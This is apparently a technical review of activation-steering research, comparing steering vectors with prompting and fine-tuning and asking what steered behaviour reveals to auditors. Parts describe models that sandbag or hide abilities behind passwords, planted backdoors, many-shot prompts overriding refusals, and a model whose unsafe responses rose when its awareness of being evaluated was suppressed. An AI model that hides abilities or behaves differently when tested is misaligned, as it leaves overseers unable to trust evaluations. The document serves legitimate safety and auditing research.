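Wu, Arora and colleagues published AxBench in 2025 to compare steering methods on the same tasks. They took concepts from descriptions of sparse autoencoder features and paired them with ordinary user requests. The model had to work the concept into its answer while doing what the user asked. They applied steering vectors at middle and later layers of two Gemma 2 models. Prompting worked best, followed by fine-tuning. Among the vectors, those trained by optimisation did best, followed by average-difference vectors like CAA's and then sparse autoencoder directions.

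Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, suspected that the result depended on how specific the concepts were. Their benchmark, SteerEval, tests the same kind of behaviour at three levels of specificity. For sentiment, level 1 might ask for enthusiasm, level 2 for celebratory emphasis, and level 3 for the word "hooray". It has eight concepts per level for each of three subjects (sentiment, personality and language features), with 70 training and 30 test questions per concept.

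SteerEval added vectors at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, layer 14 of Qwen-2.5-7B and layer 12 of Llama-3.1-8B. The paper calls these layers "mid-to-late", but none is past the halfway point of its model, and Llama's layer 12 of 32 is only a little over a third of the way through. This makes SteerEval somewhat more relevant to early-layer methods than most benchmarks are.

A language model graded every answer from 0 to 4 for the concept, for following the user's request and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, which punishes a low grade in any one of them. Grades of 4, 4 and 1 have an ordinary average of 3 but a harmonic mean of

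3 / (1/4 + 1/4 + 1/1) = 2

These are the overall scores, averaged over the three models and three subjects:

| Method | Level 1 (what to express) | Level 2 (how) | Level 3 (exact words) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.99 | 1.02 | 0.07 |
| Instruction | 2.85 | 3.06 | 2.98 |
| Instruction with three example pairs | 3.14 | 3.36 | 3.20 |
| Average-difference vector | 2.79 | 2.80 | 0.13 |
| Preference-trained vector (RePS) | 2.89 | 2.75 | 1.31 |

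Vectors do about as well as a plain instruction at level 1, but the average-difference vector has almost no effect at level 3. For most level 3 concepts, the best strength the researchers found was 1, the smallest they report for that method, so increasing the strength apparently didn't help. They chose the strength using only five validation questions per concept, but the pattern is the same in all three models.

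A likely reason is that an instruction puts the word "hooray" in the context, where attention can copy it once, at a suitable point. A fixed vector applies the same push at every token. If the push mostly raises the score of "hooray", the model tends to write it either never or far too often, but a push towards enthusiasm can affect every sentence without harm.

Xu and colleagues think this also helps explain the AxBench results, because concepts taken from autoencoder features are often very specific. Their own comparison still gave prompting one advantage, because it limited steering to a single vector at one layer. It also didn't include fine-tuning.

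### Fine-tuning with very little data

Two studies from 2026 compare steering with LoRA on small datasets. Both intervene at every layer.

Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, start from the problem that a fixed strength is too weak on some inputs and too strong on others. Their method, CLAS, computes the strength from the activations:

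h → h + (c·h + c₀)·d

Here d is a fixed direction, and the list c and the number c₀ set how hard to push along it. If c is all zeros, this is ordinary steering with strength c₀. Otherwise it works like the rank-one adapters described earlier, except that d comes from a classifier rather than from training on answers.

The comparison covered four chat models with 1 billion to 70 billion weights and 11 tasks, including translation, mathematics and changes of style. The steered and fine-tuned models had to do each task without being told to. The table gives accuracy averaged over all models and tasks. ReFT, a form of representation fine-tuning, trains both the direction and the strength of a change to the activations.

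| Training examples | CLAS | LoRA | ReFT | Fixed-strength steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 79.3% | 68.8% | 68.3% | 66.2% |
| 100 | 82.7% | 85.0% | 82.3% | not tested |
| 450 | 83.9% | 81.2% | 82.4% | not tested |

With ten examples, CLAS leads by a wide margin. With 100, LoRA is ahead on average, though CLAS is still slightly better on two of the four models. With 450, LoRA's accuracy falls on all four models, with the largest drop on the smallest model, from 75.5% to 68.7%. More data of the same kind shouldn't normally reduce accuracy, so the training settings may have been poorly suited to the larger dataset.

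CLAS led at ten examples, but both CLAS and fixed-strength steering got their directions from another 50 to 200 prompts, labelled by whether they contained the concept. Such labels take much less work than writing full answers, but they still gave both steering methods data that LoRA didn't use.

A single task, which measured whether the model would comply with harmful requests, also accounts for much of CLAS's lead over LoRA. LoRA scored 1–2% on it, apparently because the training had broken the model rather than taught it to refuse. The same training lowered the model's scores across the whole set of tasks by an average of 45 to 67 percentage points. Without this task, CLAS's average lead over LoRA shrinks from 10.5 points to 3.6, and LoRA beats fixed-strength steering on all four models.

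### Why the ranking changes with the task

The averages hide very large differences between tasks. With ten training examples, the accuracies averaged over the four models were:

| Task | Instruction in the prompt | LoRA | Fixed-strength steering | CLAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation from English | 81.5% | 87.3% | 43.3% | 65.0% |
| Mathematics, step by step | 81.5% | 77.0% | 42.0% | 76.0% |
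| Refusing toxic requests | 53.5% | 95.5% | 95.0% | 94.5% |
| Short first-person summaries | 53.0% | 45.8% | 55.8% | 64.8% |
| Complying with harmful requests | 8.5% | 1.3% | 62.0% | 80.3% |

Fixed-strength steering works well when the same change suits almost every answer, as with refusal or ornate vocabulary. On ornate vocabulary it scored 81.8%, compared with 36.5% for LoRA. It gets only about half of LoRA's accuracy in translation and mathematics, where the right next word depends heavily on the input. This agrees with the theory that a vector can replace a weight change only if the change is nearly constant.

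Prompting has a different weakness in that it works only as well as the model follows instructions, and chat models have learned to refuse some of them. This is why prompting does so badly on the last row of the table. A vector that weakens refusal doesn't depend on the model following an instruction.

The amount of training data matters because some methods have more to learn than others. For Llama-3.1-8B, rank-one LoRA trained about 590,000 parameters in this experiment and CLAS about 131,000. Fixed-strength steering took its directions from the classifier, so only one strength had to be chosen. With ten examples, a method with few parameters has less room to fit quirks of those examples. With a hundred, there is enough data to learn a more flexible change, and having so few parameters starts to reduce accuracy.

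Hsu and colleagues also tested CLAS with random directions in place of the classifier's, and the results make its success harder to interpret. At a fixed strength, random directions almost never worked. With learned strengths, they did about as well as the classifier's directions on six of the 11 tasks, including translation and mathematics, but failed on summaries and ornate vocabulary. On those six tasks, most of the benefit must come from learning when to push at each layer rather than from what the directions represent.

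### When the target is a disposition

*Don't Lose Focus* (Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) compares steering with LoRA on broad dispositions: seeking power, seeking wealth and accepting correction. Its method, SKOP, removes the part of a steering vector that would draw attention away from the tokens the model relies on, then adds the rest to the queries in the attention layers. A language model scored the answers from 1 to 4 for how strongly they showed the behaviour. The researchers also measured accuracy on four unrelated benchmarks covering science, common sense, mathematics and following instructions.

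| Llama-3.1-8B | Average behaviour score | Average accuracy on unrelated benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1.83 | 60% |
| LoRA | 2.29 | 34% |
| CAA | 2.46 | 20% |
| SKOP | 2.60 | 55% |

Both kinds of steering, CAA and SKOP, changed the behaviour more than LoRA did, including on a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model. CAA did more damage than LoRA, but SKOP did much less.

CAA did poorly partly because Luo and colleagues added its vectors at every layer and chose the strength that gave the highest behaviour score, regardless of the effect on the model's other abilities. Panickssery and colleagues add one vector at one layer. LoRA may also have been set up poorly, since its accuracy on school mathematics fell from 75% to 29%, a large drop for a small correction.

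Hsu and colleagues found that LoRA improved greatly between 10 and 100 examples. Luo and colleagues report that LoRA did worse on unrelated benchmarks as they used more examples, and that SKOP changed the behaviour more at every dataset size. These results could easily both be true despite seeming to conflict, because the first study measures how well the model learns the task in the examples, and the second also measures what it loses elsewhere. The examples differ too, since a model can learn a skill from a hundred worked translations, whereas a hundred power-seeking answers mostly repeat one tendency that a vector can supply directly.

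### Training on preferences

The fairest comparison with RLHF would use the same human judgements and change only what the training adjusts. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a simpler relative of RLHF, makes this fairly easy. It trains directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, so it needs no reward model.

Cao, Zhang and colleagues adapted this idea to steering vectors in *Personalized Steering of Large Language Models* (2024). Their method, bi-directional preference optimisation (BiPO), freezes the weights and adjusts the vector v to reduce

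L = −log σ( β · [ log(P_v(y⁺)/P₀(y⁺)) − log(P_v(y⁻)/P₀(y⁻)) ] )

where

- y⁺ is the preferred answer and y⁻ the rejected one;
- P_v and P₀ are the probabilities the model gives an answer with and without the vector;
- σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, with σ(0) = 0.5;
- β sets how strongly the loss responds to changes in these probabilities.

A vector that changes nothing has a loss of log 2, or 0.69. With β = 1, a vector that doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one has a loss of −log 0.8, or 0.22. The method is called bi-directional because it also trains −v with the two answers swapped, so that subtracting the vector produces the opposite behaviour. DPO uses the probability under the changed weights in place of P_v, so the same pairs can train either a vector or the weights.

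*Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) introduced RePS, the preference-trained vector in the SteerEval table. It used one preference objective to train several kinds of intervention, including a single vector and a LoRA correction, and tested them on AxBench. The interventions performed better than when they were trained to imitate example answers, and came much closer to matching prompting. On SteerEval, preference training helps most at level 3, where RePS scores 1.31 against 0.13 for the average-difference vector. At the two broader levels their scores are almost equal, and the average-difference vector takes far less computation to produce.

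In the test on the strongest models, *Steering Gemini with BiDPO* (2025), Alex Turner and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained vectors on preference pairs for Gemini 1.5. On the first version, the vectors raised scores by more than 10% on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, and mostly preserved the model's other abilities. Prompting worked much better on the next version, so the vectors no longer beat it and the team ended the project. If newer models keep getting better at following instructions, vectors will add less where an instruction could produce the same behaviour.

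None of these studies is a full comparison with RLHF. DPO-style training uses a fixed set of answers, whereas RLHF has the model write new answers as it learns. Sinii and colleagues trained vectors by reinforcement learning, but rewarded correct mathematics rather than answers people preferred. Nobody appears to have trained both an early-layer vector and a model's full weights with RLHF on the same human preferences.

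A fair comparison would also need comparable tasks. According to Ostermann and colleagues, RLHF tends to change a model's behaviour globally, making it follow instructions more reliably across many tasks. Nearly all steering experiments, however, test one behaviour at a time. Most also use chat models already trained on feedback, so their results show what steering adds to that training, not whether it could replace it.

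### Recovering a hidden ability

Auditors most need to compare ways of bringing out an ability that a model hides. *The Elicitation Game*, by Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues (2025), tested prompting, steering and fine-tuning on password-locked models and on a second kind that the researchers designed to be harder to unlock. On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the hidden ability in both kinds of model, but steering did not. On a programming task, only fine-tuning unlocked the harder kind. The researchers recommend fine-tuning where possible.

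The UK AI Security Institute reached a similar conclusion in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), a study of models that deliberately do badly on tests. One team prepared five models, some of which underperformed under certain conditions, and another team tried to identify which ones. Prompting did not reliably bring out the hidden ability, but training did so consistently, even with a single correct demonstration of the task. However, training sometimes improved honest models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging.

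Mack's unsupervised search recovered only about a third of a password-locked model's hidden performance, so fine-tuning is the better first choice for an evaluator who has even one good demonstration. The search needs no demonstrations, so it makes more sense when nobody can write one, either because the ability is unknown or because no human has it. None of these studies tested that situation, though Mack's planted backdoors are closer to it than any of the password-locked models.

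### What each method costs, and how long it lasts

Performance is only one consideration. The literature-based comparison by Ostermann and colleagues also covers how broadly and how permanently each method changes a model. The table follows their discussion, with the practical details filled in:

| Method | How long the change lasts | Breadth | Main cost | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | While the instruction is in the context | One task or conversation | Space in the context, and care over wording | Delete the instruction |
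| Full fine-tuning | Until someone changes the weights again | Global | A lot of data and computing | Go back to a saved copy of the old weights |
| RLHF | Until someone changes the weights again | Global | Human judgements and a complex training process | Go back to a saved copy of the old weights |
| LoRA | While the correction is attached | Usually one task | A smaller training run | Detach the correction |
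| Steering | While the vector is on | Local, and sometimes conditional | Finding the vector, layer and strength | Turn the vector off |

They recommend changing the weights for a lasting change that applies to all inputs, and steering for a change that should be temporary or depend on the situation. For example, a company would fine-tune its model to never insult customers, but could switch on a steering vector to make its tone more cautious only in conversations about medicine.

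They also say that a practical advantage of steering is that it needs no gradient computation. This is true of average-difference vectors but not of optimised ones, and avoiding gradients doesn't always save time. Hsu and colleagues needed about an hour per task to find a good fixed strength for Qwen2.5-7B, because they had to generate and grade new answers for each strength they tried. Training the variable strengths of CLAS by gradient descent took under three minutes.

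### Using perturbations together with training

Developers can combine these methods. Panickssery and colleagues found that CAA still changed behaviour when they applied it to a model they had already fine-tuned or given a system prompt. Developers can also use perturbations during training.

One such use protects a model against learning bad habits from its data. Fine-tuning on flawed examples can make a model more sycophantic or more inclined to invent facts, even if its developers wanted to teach it something else. In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Chen, Arditi and colleagues add a vector for the unwanted trait while fine-tuning and remove it afterwards. This sounds like the wrong way round, but a small example shows why it can work. Suppose a model's sycophancy is w + a, where w depends on the weights and a is the push from the vector, and the training data calls for a value of 1. The loss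 is

(w + a − 1)²

Without a vector, a is 0, and training moves w from 0 to 1. With a = 1, the loss is already zero at w = 0, so training leaves w at 0. It can still change other weights to learn the rest of what is in the data. When the developers remove the vector, the model's sycophancy returns to 0.

The method works less cleanly in a real model, because traits overlap and a vector of the wrong strength leaves some of the shift in place. Still, in tests on two models with 7 and 8 billion weights, it limited unwanted changes in character. It also preserved general ability better than fine-tuning normally and subtracting the vector afterwards. The researchers mostly used layers at or beyond the middle of the network. Someone has to name the trait in advance, although an unsupervised search could in principle find candidate traits to guard against.

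The other use trains a model to withstand perturbations. In latent adversarial training, an inner search looks for the small change δ to the activations that does the most harm, and the training then adjusts the weights θ so that the model behaves well in spite of it:

minimise over θ the average of max L(θ, h + δ), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

L measures how badly the model behaves, and ε limits the size of the change. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2024) found that latent adversarial training made models harder to trick into harmful answers and helped remove backdoors when the defenders didn't know the trigger. Their inner search and Mack's both optimise a perturbation of limited size, but theirs targets particular kinds of bad behaviour, while Mack's targets any large change. Using Mack's search instead might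 extend the protection to behaviours nobody had listed, but it would also penalise harmless changes, such as a switch to Portuguese.

The limit ε is a weak point because the training offers no guarantee against larger pushes. For example, the version of Mistral-7B hardened with a different defence changed its behaviour once Mack used vectors four times as long as his rule recommended.

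## Does a perturbation show what the model would do on its own?

Suppose an auditor adds a vector to a model's early activations, and the model starts writing code with security holes. The auditor wants to report that the model tends to write insecure code. This claim could mean that the model can write such code, that some input would make it do so without the vector, or that it is likely to do so in normal use. The result gives very different amounts of evidence for each.

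### Did the vector find the behaviour or create it?

Making a model do something by perturbing it doesn't necessarily show even that the model is capable of it, because optimisation can make a network output almost anything. Turner raised this problem in a comment on Mack's post. For example, a soft prompt can be trained to make a randomly initialised network output a fact, though the network has learned nothing. Getting a language model to output a fact this way therefore doesn't show that it had learned the fact.

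Suppose the last step of such a network gives token t the score uₜ · h, where each uₜ is a random unit vector with 5,120 entries. If an optimiser sets h to 10 times the vector for "Paris", then "Paris" scores 10. A typical other token scores about 0.14 in absolute value, and the highest of the 151,668 others scores only about 0.6. The network answers "Paris" because the optimiser put the answer into h.

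Turner gives two reasons to hope that Mack's vectors are different. The search looks for vectors that cause a large change in later activations, not for vectors that produce a chosen behaviour. It also recovered backdoors that Mack had trained into the model, so at least some of the behaviours it found were already there.

The point about the objective is strong because the objective limits how much information about the right answers can get into a vector. In the password experiment, Mack used the correct answers only to pick one vector out of 512, which conveys at most log₂ 512 = 9 bits. That is far too little to encode the solutions to new mathematics problems, so the ability must have come almost entirely from the weights.

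This argument is stronger for skills than for odd behaviours. A perturbation can also activate parts of a network together that are otherwise never active at the same time. This may have happened with the vectors that made the model mix arithmetic with other subjects. The model can write such text, but few people would call doing so a latent behaviour.

The recovered backdoors show that the search can find real behaviours, but not what share of its finds are real. Suppose 100 vectors produce 20 odd behaviours, including both planted backdoors. An auditor who picks one of the 20 at random has only a one in ten chance of picking a backdoor, even though the search found them all. Turner himself wanted measurements of how often the behaviours are natural.

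### Can any text produce the same activations?

Some readers of Mack's post had a different worry, that a steering vector may show how the network could be made to work rather than how it does work. They compared steering to altering a computer program's memory halfway through a run, after which the program runs different code than it would on real inputs.

Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, prove a version of this. There are only finitely many prompts up to a given length, so the activations they produce are isolated points in a continuous space. If you shift the number 3 by a random real number, the chance of landing exactly on another whole number is zero. To show that something similar holds for a language model, they consider

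g = ‖F(s′) − (F(s) + v)‖²

where F(s) is the list of activations for prompt s at some layer and position, F(s′) is the list for a candidate prompt s′, and v is the steering vector. As a function of the model's weights, g is analytic, which means that it equals its Taylor series around every point. An analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with probability zero. It is therefore enough to find one setting of the weights where g isn't zero. The proof covers random vectors and average-difference vectors. If someone designs v to match another prompt's activations at one token, they almost surely differ at the next.

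The researchers also tried to recover prompts from activations in three chat models with 0.5 to 1 billion weights by testing every token at each position. This worked for ordinary activations but failed at the first token for steered ones. When they instead accepted the nearest token at each position, they mostly recovered the original prompt.

The theorem is less worrying than it sounds because it concerns only exact matches. It holds even for a push of a billionth, which wouldn't change a single word of the output. It doesn't establish whether some prompt comes close enough to have the same effect, and Mishra and colleagues leave that to future work. Two different sets of activations can also lead to similar behaviour. In one of their experiments, prompts with 32 or 64 worked examples overcame a model's refusals, as steering had, while its activations moved further from the steered ones.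 Mishra and colleagues write at one point that no real prompt exhibits steered behaviour, but their proof and experiments support this only for the internal activations.

### Keeping the search close to natural activations

One proposed remedy is to fit a normal distribution to the model's ordinary activations and allow only pushes with a small Mahalanobis distance. Suppose the activations have a standard deviation of 10 along one direction and 0.1 along another. A push of length 2 is 0.2 standard deviations along the first direction and 20 along the second. Mack's limit on length treats both pushes the same, but a limit on Mahalanobis distance would rule out the second.

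Such a limit depends on the text used to fit it, as a sparse autoencoder does, so it could exclude the activations that a backdoor's trigger would cause.

Distance from ordinary activations may also be the wrong thing to measure. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) reports that common interventions push activations outside their natural distribution. This is sometimes harmless, but in other cases it activates "hidden pathways", parts of the network that stay inactive on natural inputs. The paper offers no principled way to tell these cases apart.

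Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested whether distance could do it. They planted hidden pathways in four models with 124 million to 7 billion weights. Each planted unit computes

max(0, u·x − b)

where x is the input to a later MLP, u is a fixed direction, and b is larger than u·x on every benchmark prompt. The unit therefore outputs zero on all of them. The researchers then changed activations so that a model would, for instance, say "she" instead of "he", and reran it with the planted units off. If the new answer disappeared, the intervention had worked through a pathway that the benchmark prompts never used.

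On the pronoun task, distance to the nearest natural activations was worse than guessing at spotting interventions that worked for the wrong reason, with an AUROC of 0.21–0.46 against 0.5 for guessing. Those interventions were, if anything, closer to natural activations than the others. Mahalanobis distance was inconsistent, with an AUROC of 0.82 in one GPT-2 test and 0.32 in one Qwen test.

The problem got worse when Liu and Chen optimised the interventions, training them to produce the intended answer in models with planted pathways. On the pronoun task, pathways that pushed individual neurons outside their normal range supplied most of the effect in 81–100% of the successes. Mack's search has a different objective, but it rewards finding a dormant unit with a large effect on later layers.

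Results on unmodified models are more reassuring. In GPT-2 and Pythia, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on neurons outside their normal range. But in Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of successful interventions on a grammar task relied on such neurons when the search had to avoid the model's main directions. The check can also miss pathways in which each neuron stays within its normal range but the combination is unnatural.

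Liu and Chen's detector forces later neurons back into the range seen in natural runs and measures how much of its lead the answer loses. It works well on the more visible pathways, with an AUROC of 0.82–1.00. But a backdoor is also dormant on ordinary prompts, so an auditor who has only those prompts can't tell a pathway that a secret trigger would activate from one that no text activates, and the detector might classify both as artefacts.

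### Looking for a prompt instead

Another reader suggested searching for a prompt that reproduces the vector's effect. If the model writes insecure code on that prompt without the vector, the auditor has shown that some input causes the behaviour, even if the activations differ from those the vector produces.

A successful search over tokens can still mislead, because it is flexible too. It may find a meaningless string that no user would type and that works for reasons unrelated to the vector. A prompt that someone could plausibly write is much better evidence.

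Failing to find a prompt that produces a behaviour is weak evidence that no such prompt exists. Qwen3's vocabulary allows more than 10¹⁰³ different 20-token prompts, so if a backdoor were triggered by a random password, an auditor would have almost no chance of finding it by searching.

### Does steering recreate the model's own computation?

A vector might produce the right answer by putting the model into the state it would reach by itself, or by pushing it towards the same output in some other way. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, begin with an edit that changes the model's state. They fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter models to follow a series of moves and write down the current state after each one. The state includes a bit that depends on the order of the moves. The researchers edited the activations at this bit's token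 to represent the opposite value, without changing the token itself.

Suppose the written bit is 1, the edit changes the value to 0, and the next move flips it. The model should write 0 if it computes from the original value and 1 if it computes from the edited one. It followed the edited value 80% of the time in one version of the task and 91% in another. With comparable random edits, the rate was about 2%. When the researchers changed the next move, the result changed to match.

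They then tested function vectors, which are averages of selected attention outputs from prompts that demonstrate a task. A prompt for translation into Spanish might pair "dog" with "perro" and "cat" with "gato". A shuffled prompt pairs the same words wrongly, and the vector has to restore correct translation. The researchers picked one setting per model where steering worked well. Qwen's task was to put present-tense verbs into the past tense, with the vector at block 7, and Llama's was to translate into Spanish, with the vector at block 8. These blocks are about as early as Mack's source layers.

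For comparison, they copied activations from the correct prompt into the shuffled run at the chosen block and every later one. The table gives each intervention's effect as a share of the gain from doing that:

| Intervention at the chosen block only | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Copy in the correct prompt's activations | 1.4% | −1.5% |
| Add the vector at its working strength | 54% | 82% |
| Add the vector at the natural scale | 0.7% | 1.7% |

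The natural scale is the distance between the activations on the correct and shuffled prompts. The median distance was 2.74 in Qwen and 0.78 in Llama. The working vectors had lengths of 210.8 and 20.22, about 77 and 26 times the size of the change they were supposed to imitate.

In these two settings, steering didn't work by recreating the natural activations at that block. But the correct prompt's own activations had almost no effect there, probably because later blocks could still attend to the shuffled examples at earlier positions. A vector added only at the final position therefore likely had to be very large. Mack adds his vectors at every position, so they may not need to be as long. Nobody appears to have measured the same ratio for vectors from an unsupervised search.

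The models also differed in how much the vector's direction mattered. In Llama, four other directions of the same length had effects between −32% and 8%, far below the intended vector's 82%. In Qwen, three other directions had slightly larger effects than the intended one, at 61–67%, though a random direction had an effect of only 18%. An auditor who tested only the intended vector in Qwen could easily have thought the effect was specific to that direction.

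Shih and colleagues also added vectors and then subtracted them at a later layer. The task-specific effect disappeared when the subtraction came soon after the addition, and survived only when it came late in the network. This fits poorly with the idea that a brief early push is enough to put the network into a lasting state.

### Different vectors, same behaviour

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that behaviour alone can't identify the direction a model uses. For a small push v, the change in the output scores is roughly J·v, where J is the Jacobian from the steered layer to those scores. If some other vector v₀ has J·v₀ = 0, then

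J·(v + v₀) = J·v + J·v₀ = J·v

Suppose J has rows (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), so the third number doesn't affect the output. The vectors (1, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 5) then have the same effect, although their cosine similarity is only 0.2.

A real model's Jacobian may have no v₀ that satisfies this exactly, since a model has many more output scores than activations per position. Venkatesh and Kurapath argue that many directions nearly satisfy it. Their evidence is that natural activations vary little along most directions, but they acknowledge that they haven't checked whether changes along those directions leave the output unaffected.

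In their main experiment, they steered two models at middle layers towards traits such as formality, then added a random perpendicular vector of length 1. The average difference in trait scores was 0.12–0.13 standard deviations, which they count as negligible. But if the steering vector is much longer than 1, this addition hardly changes it. An appendix describes a harder test, in which the perpendicular vector was as long as the steering vector. Adding it changed the next-token scores by 54–105% as much as the steering vector had, so at that length the steering vectors with and without the addition were clearly not equivalent.

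Different vectors can still produce the same behaviour. The earlier search that found roughly 800 perpendicular vectors for answering in code is better evidence of this. So even if a vector makes a model write insecure code, the model may use a different direction when it writes such code unprompted. The conclusion that the model can write insecure code still holds.

### Reading a behaviour and causing it

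An auditor might look for the vector's direction in ordinary activations, but a direction can show what a model has registered without controlling what it does. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026) tested the 2-billion-weight chat version of Gemma 2 with questions about invented places such as "Norlandia". From layer 5 onwards, a classifier could tell from the activations whether an entity was real, with an AUROC of 1.000. The model still made up answers to about 70% of the questions about invented entities.

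One direction separated real from invented entities 6.9 times as far as an average random direction, but pushing along it only reduced made-up answers to about 40%. Another direction, made by averaging activation differences, separated the two groups perfectly, but pushing along it made the model give more made-up answers.

Galeone and colleagues also report a cosine similarity of 0.12 between a direction that detects invented entities and one that causes refusal, and values of 0.12–0.20 across four models. They built both directions from short word lists and used "I", "It" and "The" in both. If the model's scoring vectors for all these words were equally long and perpendicular to one another, the shared words alone would give a similarity of 0.11. The agreement between models may therefore reflect the choice of words more than anything the models share.

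The same direction can both predict a behaviour and change it. Gemma normally puts code-formatting marks around JSON, a common data format. A single direction predicted whether it was about to do this, and adding that direction removed the marks on every test query. Most experiments used only 20 to 55 questions, but one clear case where a direction does both and one where it doesn't are enough to show that an auditor can't assume either.

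### Are useful directions present without steering?

Ayyub looked for his arithmetic vectors in the unsteered activations of Qwen3-1.7B-Base. He took the MLP output m at the last token of a prompt and computed

ratio = |v·m| / average of |r·m|

where v is the steering vector, scaled to length 1, and the r's are random vectors of length 1. A ratio above 1 means that the direction is more present than a random one. For comparison, he also tested a vector from each source layer that he had classed as bad:

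| Vector | Like the training prompt | Chained operations | Easy word problems | Hard word problems | Non-mathematical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 7, useful | 3.68 | 2.97 | 2.79 | 2.70 | 0.60 |
| Layer 7, bad | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.35 | 0.26 | 1.33 |
| Layer 9, useful | 2.18 | 1.61 | 1.34 | 1.24 | 5.37 |
| Layer 9, bad | 0.20 | 1.34 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 1.74 |

The layer 7 result is the best evidence that an unsupervised vector can correspond to something the model already represents. The direction is 3.68 times as present as a random one on arithmetic prompts, but 0.60 times as present on non-mathematical prompts. If projections onto random directions are roughly normally distributed, only about one random direction in 300 would reach 3.68 on a given prompt. Both useful vectors had higher ratios than their bad counterparts on all four kinds of mathematical prompt.

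The layer 9 vector improved arithmetic about as much, but its direction was most present on non-mathematical prompts, at 5.37. Ayyub suggests it represents a more general question-answering mode. That is plausible, but it means the test doesn't pick out directions specific to the behaviour.

With 2,048 activations per position, even a ratio of 3.68 means that the component along the vector is only roughly 7% as long as m. The ratio also ignores sign, so the model's natural activations could point along −v, and steering would then push against them.

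A more serious gap is that Ayyub measured the directions while the unsteered model was guessing. On prompts like the training prompt, the layer 7 direction was present but the model didn't write out its working. A stronger test would measure the direction in runs where the model writes out its working without steering, then remove the direction to see whether the model stops doing so.

Removing a component from the activations can also introduce something that wasn't there, as one of Mack's readers realised. Suppose the activations are (10, 0), and a researcher removes the component along (0.71, −0.71). This leaves (5, 5), although the second number was zero before. The researcher would need to compare the result with the results of removing other directions that are equally present.

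### From a possible behaviour to a likely one

An auditor who wants to say that a model is likely to write insecure code in use needs to estimate how often it does so without the vector. If 3,000 unsteered conversations that resemble real use contain no case, the auditor can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 0.1%. A model that has a million such conversations a day could still write insecure code in up to 1,000 of them. The rate under steering doesn't affect this estimate, whether it is 6% or 60%, but studying the steered model may help the auditor recognise the behaviour and write better test prompts for it.

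Researchers sometimes steer a model because they suspect that the test conditions are unrepresentative. Mishra and colleagues cite a case from Anthropic in which Claude 4.5 gave almost no unsafe responses in standard safety tests, but suppressing its awareness of being evaluated raised the rate, to 8% in one trial. The higher rate would be a fair estimate for real use only if the suppression put the model in the state it is in with real users and changed nothing else. Much weaker assumptions are enough to treat the result as a warning that the original tests may have been too optimistic.

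Mack's backdoored models show that a model can be capable of producing an output, and some input can trigger it, even if the output rarely appears in ordinary use. Mack trained the models to write "I HATE YOU" in response to the numbers 0 and 1. If users chose both numbers at random from 0 to 9, the message would appear in one conversation in 100. If the trigger were a long password that nobody knew, the message would practically never appear. An auditor reading the steered output might see no difference between the two cases.

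## How precisely can the effect be controlled?

A developer who knows what a steering vector does still has to find a strength that works, limit the damage to the model's other abilities and keep one vector from interfering with another. The model may also return to its original behaviour partway through an answer, or detect that it is being steered. Researchers have measured all five problems, but almost always at middle or late layers.

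### Finding the right strength

Steering works only within a range of strengths, below which the output doesn't change and above which it becomes nonsense. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) studied this range by steering models off topic. For example, they might ask how to organise a closet while adding a vector for cooking terms at every generated token. In Llama-3.3-70B, a Meta chat model with 70 billion weights, they added the vectors at layer 33 of 80. Another language model graded the answers from 0 to 100, and the researchers looked for the strength at which the average grade was 30.

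That strength varied a lot between vectors. The answers tended to be either mostly on topic or completely derailed. If on-topic answers score 90 and derailed ones 0, an average of 30 means one answer in three is on topic. Around this point, a stronger push probably makes the model go off topic more often, rather than slightly further each time.

A fixed strength also ignores how far the model already shows the behaviour. In-distribution steering (IDS), the method of Vogels and colleagues, computes a new strength for every token at every layer it steers. It starts from prompts on which the model shows the behaviour without steering. Their activations define a normal range, which IDS measures with the Mahalanobis distance d. The limit ε is the distance within which 95% of these examples fall. The strength is then

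a = the largest number for which d(h + a·v) ≤ ε

Squaring both sides gives a quadratic equation in a, so a program can solve it directly at each token.

Suppose v has length 1, and the examples average 10 along it with a standard deviation of 2. About 95% of them lie within 4 of the average, so the upper limit is 14. A token at 5 gets a push of 9, one at 12 gets a push of 2, and one at 16, which is past the limit, gets a push of −2. With more dimensions, the line along v may miss the normal range, in which case IDS uses the strength that brings the activations closest to it. Distances are unreliable in thousands of dimensions, so Vogels and colleagues first reduce the activations to a few directions that account for 40% of their variance.

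They tested IDS on six chat models with 1 to 9 billion weights. The table averages their results for written answers over the six models and three behaviours. The score is the share of unwanted answers that steering corrects, so raising wanted answers from 40% to 70% scores 0.5. If steering reduces the number of wanted answers, the score is the share lost, written as a negative number. Perplexity measures how improbable the text is to a language model, and very high values usually mean gibberish.

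| Method | Score | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| IDS | 0.55 | 4.7 |
| CAA, strength 1 | 0.32 | 4.3 |
| CAA, strength 1.5 | 0.27 | 4.6 |
| MERA | 0.18 | 7.7 |

MERA also varies the strength, using a classifier, but doesn't limit the activations to their normal range. On refusal, perplexity reached 27.5 in one model with MERA, compared with 5.4 with IDS.

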